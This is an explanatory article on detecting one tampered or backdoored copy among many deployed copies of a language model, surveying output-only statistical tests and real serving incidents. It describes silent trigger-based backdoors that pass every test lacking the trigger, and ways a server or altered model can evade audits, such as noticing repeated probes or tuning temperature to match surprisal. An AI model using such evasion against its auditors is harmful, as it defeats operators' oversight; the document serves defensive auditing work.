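# Finding one altered AI model among many near-identical deployed copies

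## The problem of one altered model among many copies

A company that offers a large language model to the public runs many copies of it at once on many machines, and sends each request to whichever machine has spare capacity. All copies should have the same weights and instructions. An altered copy is one whose weights or instructions someone changed without authorisation. The change may be an attack, such as an employee or intruder planting hidden behaviour on one server, but faulty updates and misconfigured machines can look much the same from outside. An auditor, who may work for the operator, a customer or a regulator, has to find the altered copy among hundreds or thousands that should be identical.

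The auditor often has output-only access, which means seeing the text or labels that a copy returns but not its weights, its internal computations or the probabilities behind its choice of words. The task is then statistical, because the outputs of unaltered copies also vary from run to run. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which one model received the same input 1,000 times, with random sampling switched off, and produced 80 different outputs.

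### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a very large collection of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights, and they stay fixed while the model is in use. The model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. The serving software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. At temperature 0 the software takes the most likely token, and at temperature 1 it draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities. Most services also place standing instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's text.

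Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, which changes the weights. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, such as 4 or 8 instead of 16, to save memory and computation, and shifts the token probabilities slightly. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input feature, the trigger, is present. A coding model with a backdoor might write sound code unless the request contains a certain rare phrase.

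### The formal problem

An auditor has access to N copies of a model, of which at most d are altered. Given input x, an unaltered copy returns output y with probability P(y | x), and an altered copy returns it with probability Q(y | x). With each query, the auditor chooses a copy and an input and receives one output. The auditor must identify exactly which copies are altered with probability at least 1 − δ, for an error probability δ chosen in advance, using as few queries as possible.

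Most published work deals with a single suspect model or service. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, consider a customer who pays for a named model and suspects the provider of serving a cheaper one. They test the null hypothesis that the provider's output distribution equals that of the advertised model on the customer's prompts, against the alternative that it differs on some of them. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, compare one service with itself at an earlier date. The operator of a fleet must also identify which copy is altered in order to take the right machine out of service.

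Detecting an altered copy without locating it can also be the harder task if the auditor cannot choose which copy answers. Suppose all requests go to one shared address and the system spreads them evenly over 1,000 copies. The auditor then sees a blend of 99.9% P and 0.1% Q. Cai and colleagues studied such blends to model a provider that sends only part of its traffic to a substitute. For each of two Llama models with 70 billion parameters, they mixed in outputs from a quantized version. When the quantized version supplied 20% of the outputs, 200 times the share from one altered copy in 1,000, a statistical test on the text flagged the blend about 5% of the time, which is how often it would have flagged an honest provider. Being able to address copies one by one would therefore probably help an auditor more than a better test.

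An auditor who has a reference, meaning a trusted copy they can run, can test each suspect separately against it. Otherwise, the auditor compares the copies with each other and treats the majority's behaviour as the reference. This works as long as most copies are sound, but it fails if someone altered all of them in the same way. If there are only two copies and they disagree, the auditor can't tell from the disagreement which one was altered.

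A reference can become outdated, though. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026), which covers services that sell a model at a chosen level of reasoning effort, warns that answers recorded in advance may no longer match the official model on the day of the audit. An auditor who relies on them may mistake the developer's own update for a violation by the service. The paper's method avoids this by sending two requests to the same service at the same moment and comparing the replies. An auditor can do something similar with a fleet by putting one question to many copies within the same minute.

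### A fleet of 1,000 copies

If an operator has 1,000 copies and one of them is altered, then N = 1,000 and d = 1. The difficulty of the search depends almost entirely on how the alteration affects ordinary answers.

In case A, someone has lightly fine-tuned the altered copy, and its outputs shift slightly everywhere, so each question provides very little evidence. An experiment by Cai and colleagues illustrates how little, though the change they tested was quantization. They trained text classifiers on 10,000 samples per model version to distinguish the output of quantized models from that of the originals. Accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.7%, no better than chance, although the same kind of classifier had separated entirely different models about 98% of the time. Reading more transcripts will not help much in case A. The auditor needs better questions, or many repetitions of the same one.

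In case B, the altered copy was trained to have a backdoor, and the training also slightly changed its responses to ordinary inputs. The auditor can therefore find this copy without knowing the trigger. However, the changes may be strong on some inputs and absent on others, so repeating one badly chosen question can waste the whole budget.

In case C, the backdoor changes outputs only when the input contains its trigger. On all other inputs, Q equals P exactly, so no number of them can distinguish the altered copy from the other 999. Detection therefore depends on the trigger rate ε, the share of inputs from a given source that contain the trigger. If ε is zero for the auditor's questions, the altered copy passes every test built from them.

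### Measuring a difference between copies

Suppose a probe, an input chosen to reveal an alteration, has two possible answers. An unaltered copy answers "yes" half the time and the altered copy 60% of the time. The auditor gives a copy the probe 100 times and flags the copy if it answers "yes" at least 59 times.

The false-alarm rate is the probability that a test flags an unaltered copy, here 4.4%. Power is the probability that it flags an altered one, here about 62%. The test is usable for a single suspect copy. Across the fleet, though, it flags about 44 of the 999 unaltered copies and still has about a 38% chance of missing the altered one. To keep the chance of any false alarm in the fleet near 1%, the false-alarm rate per copy has to be about one in 100,000.

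Lowering the threshold raises both power and the false alarm rate. The AUC, the area under the curve that plots power against the false alarm rate, summarizes a test's performance over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen altered copy scores higher than a randomly chosen unaltered one, with ties counted as half, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. A single answer to the probe above, scored 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", has an AUC of 0.55. Even an AUC close to 1 can be too low to single out one altered copy in a fleet. Karvonen and colleagues report an AUC above 0.999 for detecting 4-bit quantization from 300 output tokens, given a trusted reference and a shared random seed. At exactly 0.999, about one of the 999 unaltered copies would still outscore the altered one on average.

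Two other quantities measure the difference between P and Q, regardless of the test used. Total variation distance is the largest difference between any event's probability under P and its probability under Q. It is 0.10 for the 50% and 60% probe, so no test based on one answer can have power that exceeds its false-alarm rate by more than 0.10. Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average evidence per answer when the altered copy is answering. It is the sum of Q ln(Q/P) over the possible answers, which here is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.5) ≈ 0.020.

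| "Yes" from an unaltered copy | "Yes" from the altered copy | Total variation distance | Kullback–Leibler divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| 50% | 51% | 0.01 | 0.0002 |
| 1% | 2% | 0.01 | 0.0039 |
| 0% | 1% | 0.01 | infinite |

The divergence matters more than the total variation distance for estimating how many queries are needed. With n answers from one copy, the false-alarm rate of the best test shrinks roughly as e to the power −n times the divergence. A false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 therefore takes about 570 answers per copy for the probe in the top row and more than 57,000 for the 50% and 51% probe. The bottom three rows have the same total variation distance, but an answer that sound copies almost never give is far better evidence than a small shift in how often a common answer appears. If sound copies never give an answer, seeing it once is enough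 to identify the altered copy, which takes about 100 queries to that copy on average.

### Fingerprints of integrity and of ownership

In this field, a fingerprint is a set of probes and a record of how a particular model answers them. Most fingerprinting research is about ownership. A developer who suspects that someone else's product runs on a stolen or relicensed copy of its model needs an ownership fingerprint that still matches if the copy has been fine-tuned, quantized or re-prompted. An auditor of a fleet needs an integrity fingerprint, meaning that the model's answers should no longer match the record if anyone alters the model.

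Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues (2026), in *FLIPS*, tested LLMmap, a leading ownership method, on models whose weights had been edited to remove refusal behaviour. LLMmap generally identified them as the originals. That is the right answer for an owner, but a safety auditor relying on it would miss the alteration.

Their own method asks a model to write random sequences of two tokens. Models do this poorly, and each configuration departs from randomness in a different way. A classifier trained on 57 statistics of the sequences picked the correct configuration out of 237, covering 25 models, 77% of the time from 32 queries. An adapted LLMmap reached at most 33%. The results were much weaker when 10% of the configurations were new to the classifier. It caught 41% of the new configurations, and only 23% of those it flagged as new were in fact new. These weaker figures are more relevant to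 finding an altered copy, which is normally new to the classifier because the auditor has no recording of the alteration. However, the fleet auditor's task is easier because there is only one legitimate configuration to recognise, instead of 237.

### Copies that differed under one name

No public case exactly matches the fleet example, with one saboteur and one server. However, in several well-documented cases, most of them accidents, copies under a single model name behaved differently. These cases show how people discover such differences and how long that takes.

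In 2025, bugs in Anthropic's serving infrastructure degraded some of Claude's answers. Chauvin and colleagues report that the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went undetected for weeks. According to Karvonen and colleagues, one bug kept the model from picking the most likely tokens, so answers to English questions sometimes contained Thai or Chinese characters, and code contained obvious syntax errors. Engineers had identified the root causes by 12 September, and the company closed the incident on 17 September, according to its incident log, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025). If requests were spread evenly, 16% would correspond to 160 copies in the fleet of 1,000, with symptoms that any user could see. A single copy with a light fine-tune would be much harder to notice.

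In a second Anthropic episode, in spring 2026, the model's weights did not change. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about its coding tool to three product changes: a lower default for reasoning effort, a caching bug and a new instruction to be brief. Each affected a different part of traffic on a different schedule. The company at first found the reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback, and neither its staff's own use nor its evaluations initially reproduced the faults. The caching bug in effect had a trigger, as in case C. It discarded the model's earlier reasoning on every turn, but only in sessions that had once sat idle for more than an hour. The bug passed code review, automated tests and internal use, and engineers then took over a week to find the cause.

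Chauvin and colleagues count three incidents in 2025 in which altered system prompts went live in Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. In May, after a deliberate change, Grok began to bring up theories of "white genocide" in South Africa. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes the company as blaming an "unauthorized modification" that had circumvented its review process for prompt changes. In July, an update restored outdated instructions for 16 hours, according to xAI's account in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). xAI found the responsible lines by removing instructions and watching the effect, according to an extract from its statement posted by the blogger Willison (2025). Both changes apparently reached the whole reply bot on X at once, so comparing its copies with each other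 would have revealed nothing. Only comparison with a reference from before each change would have exposed it.

Kimi K2 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, so anyone can download the weights and sell access to it. After complaints that the model worked worse at some providers, the company published a test called *K2 Vendor Verifier*. It sends 4,000 requests to each provider and scores how well the provider's copy agrees with the official service on when to call an external tool. In the results of 15 November 2025 for one version of the model, repeat runs of the official service scored 84% on average and never below 82.71%, so Moonshot AI accepted anything above 80%. Groq scored 69.52% and Nebius 50.60%. Together passed on agreement, but only 72% of its tool calls were correctly formatted, compared with all of Groq's. Testing only agreement or only formatting would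 therefore have missed the problem at either Together or Groq.

Those gaps do not point to altered weights. An engineer who ran Kimi K2 on vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, got 218 valid tool calls, while the official service made 1,286. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* attributes most of the failures to prompt formatting. vLLM had silently dropped a setting that adds the marker for the start of the model's turn, so the model continued the user's text instead of replying. After repairs, the same setup reached 83.57% agreement, within the range Moonshot AI accepts. Moonshot AI's later post, *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, attributes a significant portion of the odd benchmark scores that users reported to wrong sampling settings, such as temperature. The company also found widespread differences between third-party services and its own.

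Other open-weight models besides Kimi also vary between services. *AgentProv* (2026) reports that Model Equality Testing, a statistical comparison of two sets of completions, flagged 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) measured hosted models across providers and concluded that a model's name is not enough to identify what a customer is using.

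The name can be ambiguous at the developer's own service too. *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's document on the model's August update, explains that "GPT-5.6 Sol" meant the new August version in ChatGPT and the older July version in its coding product Codex. An auditor who used one as the reference for checking the other would have raised a false alarm over a documented difference. In a less clear case the same month, a subscriber posted a thread on OpenAI's forum, *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*, describing a network log in which the account requested GPT-5.6 Pro and the server listed GPT-5.5 mini as the model it had used. A reply, apparently from OpenAI staff, stated that the company may temporarily limit access to certain models "based on account activity" and declined to describe the checks.

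## Telling an altered copy from harmless variation

Unaltered copies also vary in their answers, so an auditor has to know how much those answers may differ before treating a difference as evidence of alteration. That depends on what it means for two copies to be the same.

### Three senses of "the same model"

Two copies have equal weights if every stored number matches. They have equal functions if they compute the same next-token probabilities from any sequence of tokens. They have equal output distributions if the same request has the same chance of producing any particular reply from either copy. The output distribution also depends on how the model is deployed, including the system prompt, the sampling settings and the template that wraps the user's text.

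Two copies can compute the same function with different weights. For example, if an engineer swapped two units inside a layer, together with all their connections, many stored numbers would change places but the next-token probabilities would stay the same. The altered copy in case C comes close to this, because its weights differ from those of the other copies but its function differs only on inputs that contain the trigger.

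| Difference between two copies | Equal weights? | Equal function? | Equal output distribution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One is quantized | No | No | No, but the gap can be too small to measure |
| They run on different types of GPU, the chips that run most models | Yes | Except for rounding | Nearly |
| They have different default system prompts | Yes | Yes | No |

Some quantized copies differ from the original much more than others. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, applied the same statistical test to 8-bit versions of two closely related models. The test flagged the 8-bit Llama 3 8B in 79% of trials but the 8-bit Llama 3.1 8B in only 8%, barely above the 5% rate for the unquantized model.

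A change of GPU usually matters less. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) ran each of three models on two types of GPU, with identical weights. Its test, which had a target false-alarm rate of 5%, flagged the two versions of a model as different in 6% to 9% of trials. A system prompt can have a much larger effect. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) audited a service that openly adds its own system prompt to the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B. Its test flagged the service in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with longer ones.

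Whether a copy is altered depends on authorisation, so none of the three senses can settle it. Quantized copies that the operator chose to run on some machines are unaltered, even though they differ from the rest in all three senses. An intruder who gives a copy a new system prompt has altered it, even though its weights still match the others bit for bit. An auditor who sees only outputs can test only the output distribution, so any conclusion about the weights is indirect.

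### Why identical weights give different outputs

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of additions can change a sum. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* illustrates this with 0.1 and 10²⁰. Adding them and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. In another demonstration, a program added the same eight numbers, whose exact sum is zero, in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different results.

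A language model adds up thousands of products to compute each token's score. When it generates text, it typically uses no operations in which the order of additions depends on which GPU core finishes first. Thinking Machines Lab disagrees with the many engineers who say outputs vary because a GPU's parallel cores finish in an unpredictable order. It repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result each time.

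The order of the additions depends on the batch size. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the low-level programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, split up long sums differently for large and small batches. The batch size changes with traffic, so a user's answer can depend slightly on how many other people are using the service at that moment. This happens on GPUs and on other kinds of processor.

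A tiny numerical difference can grow as a model writes its answer. Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, with 1,000 tokens per answer, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token they split, with 992 going on to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The most common full answer appeared only 78 times.

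Rounding can change which token a model chooses only when two tokens are nearly tied. Once one token differs, each copy continues from a different text, so the replies diverge. Two replies that differ in hundreds of words may therefore contain only one piece of evidence, the first token where they differ. Auditors can also exploit near-ties by using border inputs, where they occur, as probes.

Mixture-of-experts models have another source of variation. They send each token through a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Karvonen and colleagues explain that, because an expert may have limited capacity, other requests in the batch can affect which experts handle a user's token. Using a different expert changes the calculation, which can change the token's score by more than rounding would.

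Hardware and software add to this variation. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts at temperature 0 to several services that offered Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and the replies never exactly matched those from their own copies. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) isolated the effect of the serving program by running five models on five serving programs and a reference implementation, with everything else fixed. The choice of program can change outputs even when the weights and sampling settings are the same.

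Batch-invariant kernels remove the largest of these sources by adding numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With them, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. But they were slower than the standard kernels. In a test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard kernels, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after one improvement. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a widely used serving program, built on this work.

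These kernels could make an operator's task much easier. If all 1,000 copies ran on the same type of GPU with the same software, unaltered copies would return identical text at temperature 0. One differing token would then prove, without any statistics, that a copy differed in some way. However, the kernels do not remove differences between GPU types or software versions, and an outside auditor cannot install them. A slightly altered copy may also return the same text as the others if the most likely token was always well ahead of the alternatives.

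### When "unaltered" covers many configurations

So far, P(y | x) has stood for the output distribution of every unaltered copy. A real fleet may have several such distributions, because the operator accepts several configurations. Let C be the set of accepted configurations and P_c the output distribution under configuration c. The null hypothesis, now composite, is that a copy's outputs come from P_c for some c in C. To keep the false-alarm rate below a chosen limit for every accepted configuration, the auditor has to set the threshold for the one most likely to trigger a false alarm.

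A wider set C therefore reduces power. The earlier probe, with "yes" rates of 50% for unaltered copies and 60% for the altered one, had a threshold of 59 out of 100 and a power of 62%. If unaltered copies on a second type of GPU answer "yes" 53% of the time, the auditor has to raise the threshold to 62 to keep the false-alarm rate below 5% on both types, and power falls to about 38%. If some accepted configuration answered "yes" 60% of the time, the probe could not distinguish it from the altered copy.

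Leaving an accepted configuration out of C causes false alarms instead. For example, some services apply penalties that discourage a model from repeating itself. When Mei and colleagues left these penalties out of their set, their test flagged the service run by Qwen's own developer in 26.9% of audits with short replies. Including them lowered the rate to 3.5%.

What belongs in C depends on which differences the operator is willing to accept, and statistics cannot determine that. When Gao and colleagues audited commercial services, they accepted both 32-bit and 16-bit versions of Llama models. They compared each service with both versions and flagged it only if it differed significantly from both. This rule controls false alarms but, as they note, can reduce the test's power.

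The operator of a fleet often has an advantage over a customer because the operator may have records of which GPU and software each copy uses. With those records, the auditor can compare a copy with a reference in the same configuration. The null hypothesis is then a single distribution again, and the test regains the statistical power it had lost.

### Comparing two samples of text

Gao and colleagues treat the audit as a comparison between two samples of replies, one from the suspect and one from the reference. Their procedure, Model Equality Testing, has five steps:

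1. The auditor chooses a set of prompts. In the main experiments these were 25 short fragments from Wikipedia in five languages, and the model had to continue each one for up to 50 tokens at temperature 1.
2. The auditor collects replies from the suspect and the reference, about ten per prompt from each.
3. For every pair of replies to the same prompt, the auditor counts the positions at which both have the same token. This count is called the Hamming kernel.
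4. The auditor adds the average count within the reference sample to the average count within the suspect's sample, and subtracts twice the average count between the two samples. The result estimates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which is zero if the two distributions are equal.
5. The auditor works out how large this number gets by chance, either by drawing both samples from the reference many times or by repeatedly shuffling the replies between the two samples. The test flags the suspect if fewer than 5% of these chance results are as large as the real one.

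On the "yes" or "no" probe, two answers from unaltered copies agree 50% of the time. Two answers from the altered copy, which answers "yes" 60% of the time, agree 52% of the time. An answer from an unaltered copy and one from the altered copy agree 50% of the time. The MMD is 0.50 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.02. If the altered copy answered "yes" 55% of the time, the MMD would be 0.005, so halving the shift cuts the statistic to a quarter. This is partly why small alterations take so many samples to detect.

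The Hamming kernel compares replies one position at a time, so it can miss differences in which words occur together. Suppose the reference replies "red red" or "blue blue" equally often, while the suspect replies "red blue" or "blue red" equally often. They never give the same reply, but each color appears half the time at each position, so the MMD is zero. Other kernels can in principle detect any difference, but Gao and colleagues found them less powerful for small samples, because a test that looks for exact repeats of a whole reply may find none.

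With ten replies per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantization and watermarking, which subtly biases word choice so the provider can later recognise the model's text. Power depended heavily on the model. For 4-bit quantization, it was at least 93% on four Llama models but only 12% on Gemma-2 9B.

The results on fine-tuning are more relevant to case A. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B at a low learning rate on a dataset of 1,000 examples, and power exceeded 50% after only 42 training steps. This was true even when the training data was computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia, so training on one subject had detectably changed the model's answers on another. That is encouraging for case B as well, because an attacker who trains a backdoor into a copy may find it hard to leave the copy's other behaviour unchanged.

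Cai and colleagues got worse results from the same kind of test. Its power against 8-bit versions of three small models stayed below 20%, even for Llama 3 8B, which Gao and colleagues had detected 79% of the time. Part of the gap may be because Cai and colleagues used shuffling to estimate chance results, which Gao and colleagues warn can reduce power. An auditor should measure the test's power on the fleet's own model before relying on published figures.

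The test also cannot identify the cause of a difference. In the audit that flagged 11 of 31 commercial Llama services, Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the published weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Samples suggested that its replies varied less than the reference model's. When asked to continue a passage about a book, the reference model invented several publishers and dates, while Perplexity's gave only one publisher and one year. Either changed weights or a lower temperature could have that effect.

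### Ranking each reply against the reference

Sending one prompt ten times is unusual, and a dishonest server could notice it and answer honestly. The Rank-based Uniformity Test (RUT) of Zhu and colleagues sends each prompt to the suspect only once and works with ordinary user prompts. However, it needs the reference model's weights and much more local computation.

For each of 100 prompts, the auditor collects one reply from the suspect and 100 from the reference model. The reference model then scores every reply. At each position in a reply, it ranks all the tokens in its vocabulary from most to least likely. A reply's score is the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks, so a reply made up entirely of top-ranked tokens scores 0 and unusual wording scores higher.

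Next, the auditor ranks the suspect's reply by score among the reference's 100 replies to the same prompt, breaking ties at random. If it scores higher than 90 of them, its position r is 0.90. For an unaltered copy, r is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If an alteration makes unusual tokens more common, the values of r cluster near 1.

The last step tests whether the n values of r are spread evenly. The auditor sorts them from smallest to largest and computes the Cramér–von Mises statistic:

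ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎]²

Here r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest value and the sum runs over all n values. With four prompts, the evenly spaced values 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875 give 0.02, the lowest possible result. The values 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 give 0.38. The test flags the suspect if an unaltered copy would produce a result this large less than 5% of the time.

Zhu and colleagues varied the share of replies that came from an altered model from 0% to 100% and reported the average power over all shares. An auditor who can address an altered copy directly gets all replies from that copy, so these averages understate the power in that case.

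| Alteration | Average power of RUT | Average power of MMD |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit quantization, three models | 0.39 to 0.64 | 0.21 to 0.63 |
| 8-bit quantization, three models | 0.05 to 0.13 | 0.04 to 0.16 |
| Hidden system prompt that removes safety limits, two models | 0.86 to 0.90 | 0.75 to 0.82 |

RUT also detected fine-tuning on 500 examples within the first pass through the data, whether the examples were harmless or harmful. Neither test was very good at detecting 8-bit quantization. The comparison somewhat favours RUT, because each test could send the suspect only 100 requests. This limited MMD to ten prompts instead of the 25 that Gao and colleagues used, while RUT could use another 10,000 replies from the reference.

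RUT was less sensitive than the MMD test to trivial differences in formatting. One service that offered Mistral 7B left out the space at the start of each reply. This shifted every character by one position, and the MMD test, which compares replies position by position, flagged the service in all trials. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the MMD test flagged it in 21% of trials, close to RUT's 19%.

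RUT's weakness is that it reduces each reply to a single number, so an altered copy passes if its replies are, on the whole, as unusual as the reference's, regardless of their content. Zhu and colleagues did not test RUT against an attacker who knows how it works.

### Counting replies that remain atypical

API-TAIL addresses a harder version of the problem, in which the service mixes replies from a substitute model into its traffic and the auditor does not know the service's sampling settings. Mei and colleagues start from the idea that changing the settings shifts all replies together, while a substitute model adds a few replies that look out of place.

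The auditor sends 200 ordinary prompts, one request each, and runs the returned text through the reference. The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability, so unlikely tokens have high surprisal. At each position t, the reference gives the surprisal sₜ of the token that appeared. It also gives the average Hₜ and the variance σₜ² of the surprisal that its own choice of token would have had there. The score of a reply is

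z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

The z-score is the number of standard deviations by which the reply is more surprising than expected. If the reference always gives one token a probability of 90% and another 10%, a 100-token reply would contain ten of the less likely tokens on average, with a standard deviation of three. A reply with 20 of them would have a z-score of 3.3.

The auditor then finds the temperature between 0.30 and 1.80 at which the sum of all 200 replies' z scores is closest to zero. This removes most of the shift that unknown settings cause. The final statistic is the number of replies whose z is still above 3. To set the threshold, Mei and colleagues generated replies with the unaltered model in 16 to 19 accepted configurations. For each configuration, they found the count that honest audits exceed only 5% of the time, and used the highest of these counts. The threshold was five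 to eight replies out of 200, depending on the model and reply length.

Mei and colleagues tested the method on 26 honest services for two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it. The false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. To measure power, they replaced 10% of the replies with those of another model. For Gemma, power with 200 requests was between 0.89 and 1.00 for every substitute. For Qwen, it depended on how similar the substitute was:

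| Substitute for Qwen3.8-27B | Power, replies of up to 30 tokens | Power, replies of up to 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller sibling | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from another provider | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3.6-27B from the developer's own platform | 0.42 | 0.00 |

The last row shows that close relatives can be hard to detect. The substitute was nominally the same in the last two rows, but on long replies, changing the platform reduced the power from 0.69 to zero. Even with more evidence, from 400 requests with a quarter of the replies substituted, power was only 0.07.

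A composite null hypothesis can greatly reduce a test's power. Without the temperature alignment, the threshold had to allow for every accepted temperature at once, and power fell to zero in three of the four combinations of model and reply length. Mei and colleagues also adapted Model Equality Testing and RUT to the same set of configurations, but neither ever detected a 10% substitution on short replies. Most of the replies in that comparison came from the genuine model, so it is weak evidence of how the tests would perform for an auditor who can query each copy separately.

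For the same reason, API-TAIL seems poorly suited to case A. A light fine-tune may make all replies slightly more or less predictable, and the alignment removes that kind of shared shift. Mei and colleagues did not test fine-tuned copies. They also counted some quantized versions as legitimate, and services that used 4-bit weights passed the test on short replies.

### Replaying the random choices

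The other three tests average over the noise from random sampling. Token-DiFR, by Karvonen and colleagues, removes nearly all of that noise by using the same random numbers for the suspect and the reference.

Many serving programs choose tokens by Gumbel-Max sampling. The program takes the model's score for each token, adds a random number multiplied by the temperature, and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a generator that always produces the same sequence from the same starting value, or seed. If the auditor can set the seed, the reference can add the same random numbers and should nearly always pick the same token.

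The auditor sends a prompt with a known seed and runs the returned text through the reference in a single pass. At each position, the auditor subtracts the total of the returned token from the highest total. This difference is the margin, and it is zero if the reference would have picked the same token. The following invented example uses a temperature of 1 and a vocabulary of three tokens:

| Token | Reference's score | Random number from the seed | Total |
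|---|---|---|---|
| Queens | 2.00 | 0.10 | 2.10 |
| New | 1.50 | 0.70 | 2.20 |
| Brooklyn | 0.20 | −0.30 | −0.10 |

The reference would pick "New", which it scores at 2.20. If the copy also returned "New", the margin is 0. If it returned "Queens", the margin is 2.20 − 2.10 = 0.10, which a small rounding difference could explain. If it returned "Brooklyn", the margin is 2.20 − (−0.10) = 2.30, and the copy's scores must have been quite different from the reference's. The auditor caps very large margins and then averages over all tokens. If the other nine tokens of a ten-token reply match, the reply scores 0.01 with "Queens" and 0.23 with "Brooklyn".

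Measured margins are consistent with this. For an unaltered Llama 3.1 8B, only about one token in 1,000 had a margin above 0.12, while for the 4-bit version, about one in 100 had a margin above 1.04.

Most tokens match even when a copy is quantized, so the auditor has to combine many of them. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, the AUC for detecting 4-bit quantization was 0.53 from one token, 0.98 from 100, above 0.999 from 300, and rounded to 1.0000 from 1,000. At 1,000 tokens per copy, an auditor could screen all 1,000 copies for 4-bit quantization with about a million tokens, which Karvonen and colleagues estimate would cost a few dollars. Subtler changes take more tokens to detect. When the only change was storing the model's record of earlier tokens in 8-bit form, the AUC was 0.92 from 300 tokens and 0.998 from 3,000.

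The shared seed also makes the test harder to evade. In one experiment, Karvonen and colleagues adjusted the temperature of a quantized model until the average surprisal of its text matched that of the original. A test based on average surprisal then did little better than chance. Token-DiFR still worked because the adjustment had matched only the average, not the individual token choices.

Harmless variation remains a problem when copies run on different systems. Karvonen and colleagues ran unaltered Qwen3-30B-A3B weights on Hugging Face's software, checked them against a reference on vLLM, and found an average margin of 0.06. A 4-bit version running on vLLM averaged 0.05, so by this measure a change of software looked worse than severe quantization. Both averages leave out tokens that the reference's settings ruled out. The researchers excluded the Hugging Face runs from their main set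 of accepted configurations. Even then, the test missed a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 when they pooled different GPUs, though it could detect the rise when the reference and the suspect used the same setup.

Detection also depends on how the auditor combines margins. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a bug that affected 1% of tokens by choosing at random between the two most likely tokens. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average margin did not reveal the bug, but they detected it perfectly from 10,000 tokens when they used only the largest margins. An auditor looking for the uneven traces of case B should probably compute both the overall average and a score from the largest margins.

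Token-DiFR requires the reference's weights and a service that accepts a seed and uses a known sampling procedure. Sampling at temperature 0 uses no random numbers, so the auditor doesn't need the seed. Karvonen and colleagues checked five public Llama 3.1 8B services this way in November 2025. Groq's results were close to those of the original weights, and Silicon Flow's matched the 8-bit version it advertised. The other three differed more. Two of them, Cerebras and DeepInfra, used an older prompt template and system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference. A server could pass this check and still behave incorrectly at other temperatures. A related method, Activation-DiFR, compares the model's internal values, so it needs access to more than the outputs.

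### Applying the tests to the fleet

Published results mostly use false-alarm rates of 1% or 5%, far above the one in 100,000 that the fleet requires. Common shortcuts for estimating chance results cannot establish so low a rate. With 1,000 simulated chance results, for example, an auditor can establish a rate no lower than about one in 1,000. Reaching one in 100,000 would take well over 100,000 simulations. The auditor would also need to send more queries to each copy to keep the same statistical power.

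In the table below, the case A entries for Model Equality Testing and RUT are based on published experiments with fine-tuned models, while those for API-TAIL and Token-DiFR are inferences. In case B, every test depends on whether the chosen prompts reveal the traces that the backdoor training left.

| Test | What the auditor needs | What the test assumes | Case A: slight shift everywhere | Case B: backdoor with traces | Case C: silent backdoor |
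|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Replies from the reference, several per prompt | Same sampling settings; the alteration changes how often tokens appear at particular positions | Yes, with enough replies | Yes, if the prompts show the traces | Only if a prompt contains the trigger |
| Rank-based Uniformity Test | Reference weights and about 100 reference replies per prompt | Same sampling settings; the alteration changes how unusual the wording is | Yes, with enough prompts | Yes, if the prompts show the traces | Only if a prompt contains the trigger |
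| API-TAIL | Reference weights and a list of accepted configurations | The alteration makes some replies highly atypical at any temperature | Doubtful, because alignment may remove the shift | Only if the traces are strong in several replies | Only if several prompts contain the trigger |
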